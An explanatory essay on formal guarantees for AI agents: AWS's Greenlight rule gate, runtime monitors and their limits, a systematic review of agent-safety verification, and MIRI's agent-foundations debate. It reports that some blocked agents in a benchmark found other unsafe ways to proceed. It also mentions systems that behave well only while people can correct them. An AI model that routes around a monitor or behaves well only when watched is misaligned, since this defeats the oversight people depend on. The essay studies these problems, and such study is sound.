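At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that helps companies write rules for their agents, checks the rules mathematically and enforces them. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman justified the service by saying that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

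The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more tasks will be free of them, and an agent may also correct some of its mistakes. But the basic point is sound. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without error, an agent would need to make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

A gate stops only errors that break a rule. Suppose half the agent's errors break a rule and the gate stops all of them, while the other half are mistakes the rules allow, such as paying the right supplier the wrong amount. The error rate then falls from 0.1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncaught error rises from 37% to about 61%. The agent also has to find another way to do whatever the gate refused.

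Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network address. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model then drafts rules from material the company selects, such as its procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to the gateway or to Strands Box, where the agent cannot edit them.

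According to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*, a Turkish report on the launch, the rules are written in Dogwood, so they can depend on earlier actions. When a company deploys the rules to the gateway, the limits on sessions and time windows also apply to them.

Garman also claimed that the mathematics leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, also of AWS, was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the company has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. Bice is correct, because although a formal rule has only one meaning, a language model may draft a rule that doesn't match what the company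 meant, just as models sometimes mistranslate requirements into temporal logic.

Drafting rules from past behaviour can capture sensible customs that nobody wrote down, but it can also turn a bad habit into a rule. If the payment agent has been paying every invoice a month early, the records will make this look like company policy. A person who reviews the draft has to notice the mistake. Greenlight's list of past calls that a rule would block will not help, because this rule would block none of them.

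Bice's example of a rule for an airline's agent was never to leave passengers stranded. The airline would first have to define "stranded" in terms of facts the gate can check. It might forbid the agent to cancel a booking until the agent has confirmed a seat on another flight that leaves within twelve hours. A verifier could then prove that the agent never strands a passenger by cancelling a booking too soon. But if a storm grounds the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is still stranded, and the gate has no action to block. A monitor that can only block actions cannot ensure that the agent takes a required one.

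Greenlight is still in preview, and its first customers have described plans rather than results. Delta Air Lines intends to check that its agents follow airline policy. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that government agencies, investors and banks give to lenders, and to record the reason for each decision. Mortgage rules seem better suited to this kind of checking than rules for handling stranded passengers, because they are already in writing and many concern figures on a form.

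The table compares Greenlight with the two designs from 2025.

| Design | What the checker examines | When | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meijer's proposal | the whole plan, including where its data can go | before the first step | the plan uses false information, or the task cannot be planned in advance |
| CaMeL | the source of each value and who may see it | before each use of a tool | a false value comes from a source that the rules accept |
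| Greenlight | the rules in all modelled cases, then each proposed action | before deployment and before each action | the agent makes a mistake that no rule forbids, or fails to act |

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Dantas and colleagues report two measurements of how much runtime monitors help. In one, a study of household agents that plan physical chores, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. This is a useful reduction, but a gate that checked every action and had a correct rule for every danger would have prevented all of them.

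Such rules are hard to write for a household. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave oven is harmless, and running an empty-looking one for a minute doesn't endanger anyone nearby, but doing the first and then the second is dangerous. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. A household agent may take many steps between two actions that together cause an accident.

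The other study used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing an airline booking or returning a purchase. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax".

The first percentage counts actions, while the second counts whole tasks, and one unsafe action is enough to make a task fail. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of blocking each, the monitor will block all ten only 54% of the time. The agent must also finish the task correctly for it to count as a success. An agent that gives up the first time it is blocked is safe but scores nothing, like the payment agent that holds every payment.

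The result is a reason not to judge a gate by how many actions it blocks, but it is weak evidence that blocking caused the low score. An agent that was bad at customer service would also complete few tasks safely and correctly without a monitor, so the fair comparison is with the same agent's score without one. Each finding also comes from a single study, and agents that plan better might recover from refusals more often.

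Designers can make recovery easier by giving the agent a permitted way to continue. When the $1,000 cap stops the payment agent, the gate could return a message saying that a manager can approve the second invoice, and Dogwood's rules can check that an approval matches the payment. Asking a person to approve every action works badly because, as Meijer observes, people who see constant warnings soon click "Allow" without reading them. If only one action in a thousand needs approval, the manager has time to read the invoice.

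## How mature the knowledge is

Nobody has independently repeated the measurements of how much runtime monitors help, and the same is true of many other findings about guarantees for agents. Other parts of the subject are much firmer. Löb's theorem, for instance, has stood since 1955. Five criteria help to tell the firm parts from the rest:

- Agreed definitions: researchers mean the same thing by their main terms, so their results are comparable.
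- Proved theorems: somebody has shown what follows from the definitions.
- Working tools: people other than the inventors can apply the method.
- Replicated results: independent groups repeat a measurement and get similar figures.
- Use outside the laboratory: people rely on the method where failure would cost them something.

A method can meet one criterion and fail another. A proof that anyone can check shows that the gate with a running total keeps the day's payments within $1,000. Whether an agent behind that gate still gets its work done is an empirical question, and one experiment is a poor basis for answering it.

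### The 2026 review of language-model agents

The survey by Dantas and colleagues is a systematic review, which means they fixed their search terms and selection rules before they began. In late May 2026 they searched six databases for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of language-model agents' plans, and found 71 different records. One reviewer read the titles and abstracts and discarded 24, mostly because the work involved no language model or no planning. He then read the other 47 in full and discarded nine more, which left 38 studies.

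Only 28 of the 38 studies propose or test a way to keep an agent's plans safe. Of the rest, six are surveys or general papers on how language models reason and use tools, and four are benchmarks.

The reviewer rated each study's risk of bias by asking whether it tested realistic dangers, made fair comparisons, went beyond toy tasks and disclosed its failures. He rated the risk low for six studies, moderate for 14 and high for 12, and the remaining six made no claim he could rate. The low-risk studies are mainly large benchmarks, which measure how agents fail. Most of the studies that offer a remedy have a moderate or high risk of bias.

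Dantas and colleagues then graded the evidence for nine principal claims using GRADE, a scale from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. In their version every claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four faults:

- weaknesses in how researchers did the study, such as reporting no margin of error;
- conflicting results from different studies;
- tests that differ materially from real use;
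- too little data, for example from a single study.

A grade of Very Low means that the reported figure probably differs substantially from what larger studies would find. The "verifier tax" got this grade because only one study had measured it, only in simulated customer service, and without reporting a margin of error. That study also used just two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Six other claims have the same three faults and the same grade, including the Planetarium range for translating planning problems and a claim that monitors can achieve perfect compliance in narrow settings.

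No claim was rated High, and two were rated Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that language models write grammatical temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, though these can still express the wrong rule. So neither claim is evidence that any method makes agents safer.

The scale also doesn't account for the age of the evidence. The 16 agents date from 2024 or earlier, so even carefully measured scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The planning figures are out of date for the same reason. The grades are lenient in one respect, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower every grade by one level, which would leave no claim above Low.

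A claim graded Very Low may still be true. Two later benchmarks, which the review cites but does not count among its 38 studies, also showed a gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while following all the safety rules.

### Five requirements that no approach meets

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach has all five of the properties they want:

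- soundness: a plan that passes the check really obeys the rule;
- completeness: the check covers the whole plan;
- scalability: it works on tasks of realistic length;
- semantic grounding: the formal rule means what people intended;
- utility preservation: the agent can still do its job.

Tools that check a whole workflow in advance are sound, but they need a finite, written plan, and most agents in use make up their plans as they go. One such tool found structural defects in 27% of the 18 agent workflows it checked, and it takes less than a second even on large workflows. Verified systems have handled plans of five to 30 actions, while a software-engineering task may take hundreds. A language model that reviews another model's plans can handle long and novel ones, but its approval doesn't guarantee anything about them.

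Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitors the most mature of these methods, although most of those they reviewed cover only a few steps. The gate with a running total covers any number of payments, but it can't guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

More research will not remove every gap. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can decide what a group of agents could jointly bring about in every case where the agents have perfect memories but cannot see one another's internal states. The two studies of multi-agent systems in the review avoid this problem by modelling the whole group as a single machine, so they do not capture what agents might do with private information.

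Dantas and colleagues estimate that the field is three or four years behind the verification of neural networks. That work began around 2017 with small networks that recognised handwritten digits, and now covers a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They cite the common use of temporal logic and Meta's deployment of one system, LlamaFirewall, as signs of growing maturity. But LlamaFirewall mainly detects attacks and audits the model's reasoning, and does not prove that the agent is safe. Its deployment is therefore better evidence for the maturity of monitoring than of verification.

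### How reliable is the review?

One person did the original screening, included borderline studies, and did not retain a record of each decision. To test his judgement, he and two co-authors repeated the searches in September 2026 and separately screened the 37 records they found. All three agreed on 32. Fleiss' kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

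That is good agreement, but the exercise also exposed a serious problem with the search. All three screeners accepted 20 studies that had been available in May, and the review included only ten of them. The review may have missed still more, because the second search used the same terms as the first and would tend to miss the same studies. The screeners also unanimously rejected three papers in the review because those papers translate English into logic without involving any agent. They are three of the four papers cited for the claim about grammatical formulas, one of the two claims graded Moderate.

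Nobody repeated the full-text selection or the bias ratings, so the counts are rough and another team might grade some claims differently. The general pattern of low grades is more likely to hold, because a missing study would raise a grade only if it repeated an earlier measurement or tested the method in more realistic conditions. Many of the missing papers appear to introduce new systems instead.

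### Dewey's doubts about ideal agents

GRADE is little help in judging theories of ideal agents because they rarely produce anything to measure. One alternative is to ask informed outsiders whether the work is likely to be useful. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a detailed assessment of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design, the part of its 2014 agenda about how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

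Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for this research. The version he found most convincing starts from the premise that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should understand the system before they build it. Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science, which has often led to discoveries nobody could have predicted and has given engineers a language for stating guarantees.

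He agreed with much of this, including the claim that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he had three doubts.

First, he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest thing to such a description was AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and it did not seem to have helped either. Early advanced systems would probably resemble the machine learning of the time, which was very hard to relate to such descriptions.

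Second, few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. They thought the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers also agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

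Third, Dewey thought it would be better to train systems to reason in ways that matched human examples or won human approval, and to consult people in unfamiliar situations. If people would endorse each step of a system's reasoning, the system could reach a very harmful decision only through a whole series of endorsed steps.

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance after accounting for such work. He thought 10% was enough to justify some funding, especially since few other funders were likely to provide it, but he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's expansion.

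He also pointed out a weakness in his second doubt. MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, so a lack of supporters might partly reflect poor communication. Professional philosophers had mostly ignored its work on decision theory, for example, although he believed that work was a significant advance.

### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI accepted Dewey's summary as decent but rephrased the part about mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He did not expect an advanced AI's code to need to be bug-free or proven safe. He compared the design choices to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Programs that mishandle this have caused security faults ever since.

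Soares thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Probability theory helps people design and understand machine-learning systems, and he expected a good theory of reasoning about unfinished calculations to help in a similar way.

Dewey asked for examples of specific failures that the research would prevent. MIRI said it had several kinds in mind, such as a goal that matches what people want while the system is weak and diverges as the system becomes stronger. But it expected a better understanding of agents to help with many of these at once, and said that individual open problems usually had no simple link to individual failures.

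This is a fair description of how basic science often works, and the history of C shows that an early choice can be hard to reverse. Working this way also makes the research hard to evaluate, because an outsider cannot check whether solving a problem has made any particular failure less likely. Developers have since made little use of MIRI's theorems, which supports Dewey's doubts about applicability. His preferred alternative has been far more useful in practice, but it has not produced guarantees either. Dewey had said that high confidence would require a much better theory of machine learning.

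Open Philanthropy became somewhat more positive within months. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, compared with $500,000 the year before. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives as the main reason a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but saw a better case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

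### From MIRI to Resolution

MIRI later lost confidence that the work would be ready in time. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as the new top priority, aimed at an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on ideal agents. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough, though they had not concluded that the theorems were wrong or the questions unimportant.

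The team's members continued as independent researchers, and by September 2026 several were colleagues again. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, by Gillen, lists him, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as its members. They are working on what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

Their new employer, Resolution, is a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Timaeus, an alignment theory group, launched under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in June in *Import AI 461*. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The funder is Dewey's former employer, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025). The grant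 is more than forty times the size of the one MIRI received in October 2017, but it pays for a whole portfolio of research, so it does not show that the funder has changed its mind about ideal agents.

One of Resolution's aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, theorems that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if developers use enough data and training time. Such theorems exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove a superintelligent system safe, and it is pursuing many approaches because it knows of no single one that is highly likely to succeed.

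### A field without a paradigm

Dovetail, another group that studies ideal agents, calls its field pre-paradigmatic. The word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared ideas and methods that guide a mature science. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they want to solve, but not on the concepts, theories or methods for solving them. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* adds that the problems lack well-defined criteria for success. Part of the work is to find definitions that others will accept.

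Researchers disagree about what it means for an agent to trust its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated trust as a matter of proof, while Demski and colleagues treat it as having no wish to modify the other agent. Both approaches have led to theorems, but researchers have no agreed test for which, if either, captures the kind of trust that matters for safety.

Kuhn's idea of a paradigm fits empirical sciences better than mathematics. In *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth suggest that a branch of mathematics could still have a paradigm if people generally agreed that its methods solved its problems. *Logical Induction* is a promising start by that standard, because it states a precise criterion and proves that an algorithm can meet it. Researchers would still have to agree that this is the criterion a safe agent needs.

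Dovetail hopes to turn some of the arguments that AI threatens human survival into theorems. It is not currently trying to verify software or build provably safe AI. Such a theorem could show which kinds of agents are dangerous without providing a safe one.

### The parts of a guarantee compared

The table applies the five criteria to each part of a guarantee.

| Part | Agreed definitions | Proved theorems | Working tools | Replicated results | Use outside the laboratory |
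|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | for narrow rules, but not for "harm" or "benefit" | some, such as conflicts between kinds of fairness | models that draft rules for people to review | accuracy varies widely with the model and the task | company rules for agents |
| World model | for engineered devices, but not for societies | bounds that hold if the model is accurate enough | good for machines, experimental for learned models | few for learned models | aircraft controllers and similar systems |
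| Proof | yes | very many | model checkers, Lean, AI provers | anyone can recheck a machine-checked proof | verified software, but not whole language-model agents |
| Incentives | several competing ones | yes, about idealised agents | almost none | hardly any tests on trained models | none of the theorems |
| Self-modification | partial | yes, including limits on what is possible | systems that rely on benchmarks or statistics | few | no proofs about large models |
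| Run-time checks | good for actions, newer for whole tasks | simple ones about the rules | several, some of them commercial | no principal figure independently repeated | yes |

The word "theorems" describes very different kinds of evidence in the rows on proof and incentives. The proof row includes results about programs people can run, such as the seL4 kernel, while the theorems in the incentives row are just as certain but concern only idealised agents.

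Different guarantees depend on different rows. The payment gate needs only a narrow specification, a small world model, a short proof and a run-time check. A guarantee that a self-improving agent will benefit humanity would need all six parts, and researchers don't yet agree on how to define several of them.

### Invest more, or rely on other methods?

Some researchers see this immaturity as a reason to spend more. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that testing is not enough. Cryptographers once had only vague ideas of security, then wrote precise definitions and built systems that met them. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety. It also counts impossibility proofs as progress, because they show which problems need restating. The precedent is encouraging, but defining AI safety may require deciding what is good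 for people, which cryptographers can usually avoid when they define secrecy.

Resolution argues for investing now because AI has become good at mathematics. Its founders cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. They expect theory to make automated research more reliable, since researchers can reject false progress with proofs as well as experiments. But they also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that machines still have less judgement about this than the best human researchers. The theory of ideal agents lacks good definitions, so easier proofs may help it less than they have helped software verification.

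Alignment research as a whole attracts plenty of people. The first round of a UK AISI grant programme drew more than 800 applications and funded 60. But Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams, and more money will not quickly fix that.

Others conclude instead that if theory is decades from maturity and powerful AI is a few years away, developers will have to rely on testing, monitoring and better training. Several researchers think these may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models already understand human values fairly well from human text, and that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also thinks safeguards can improve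 step by step along with the models.

David Dalrymple, who proposed guaranteed safe AI with colleagues in 2024, has become more optimistic too. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. That is still far above the risk anyone would accept for an aircraft flight.

The disagreement is largely about whether developers will notice serious failures early and be able to recover from them. When an agent books the wrong restaurant, its developer can correct it and try again. But many successful corrections are only weak evidence about the later behavior of a system that has learned to behave well only while people can correct it. Dewey expected at least some informative failures to come early but accepted that others might appear only in very capable systems.

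Gillen expects his team's work, and most other AI safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, so he generally gives higher priority to delaying it. MIRI also favors a delay. A long halt would give the theory time to mature, but governments would have to agree to it while the theory is still too immature for anyone to tell them exactly what they are waiting for.
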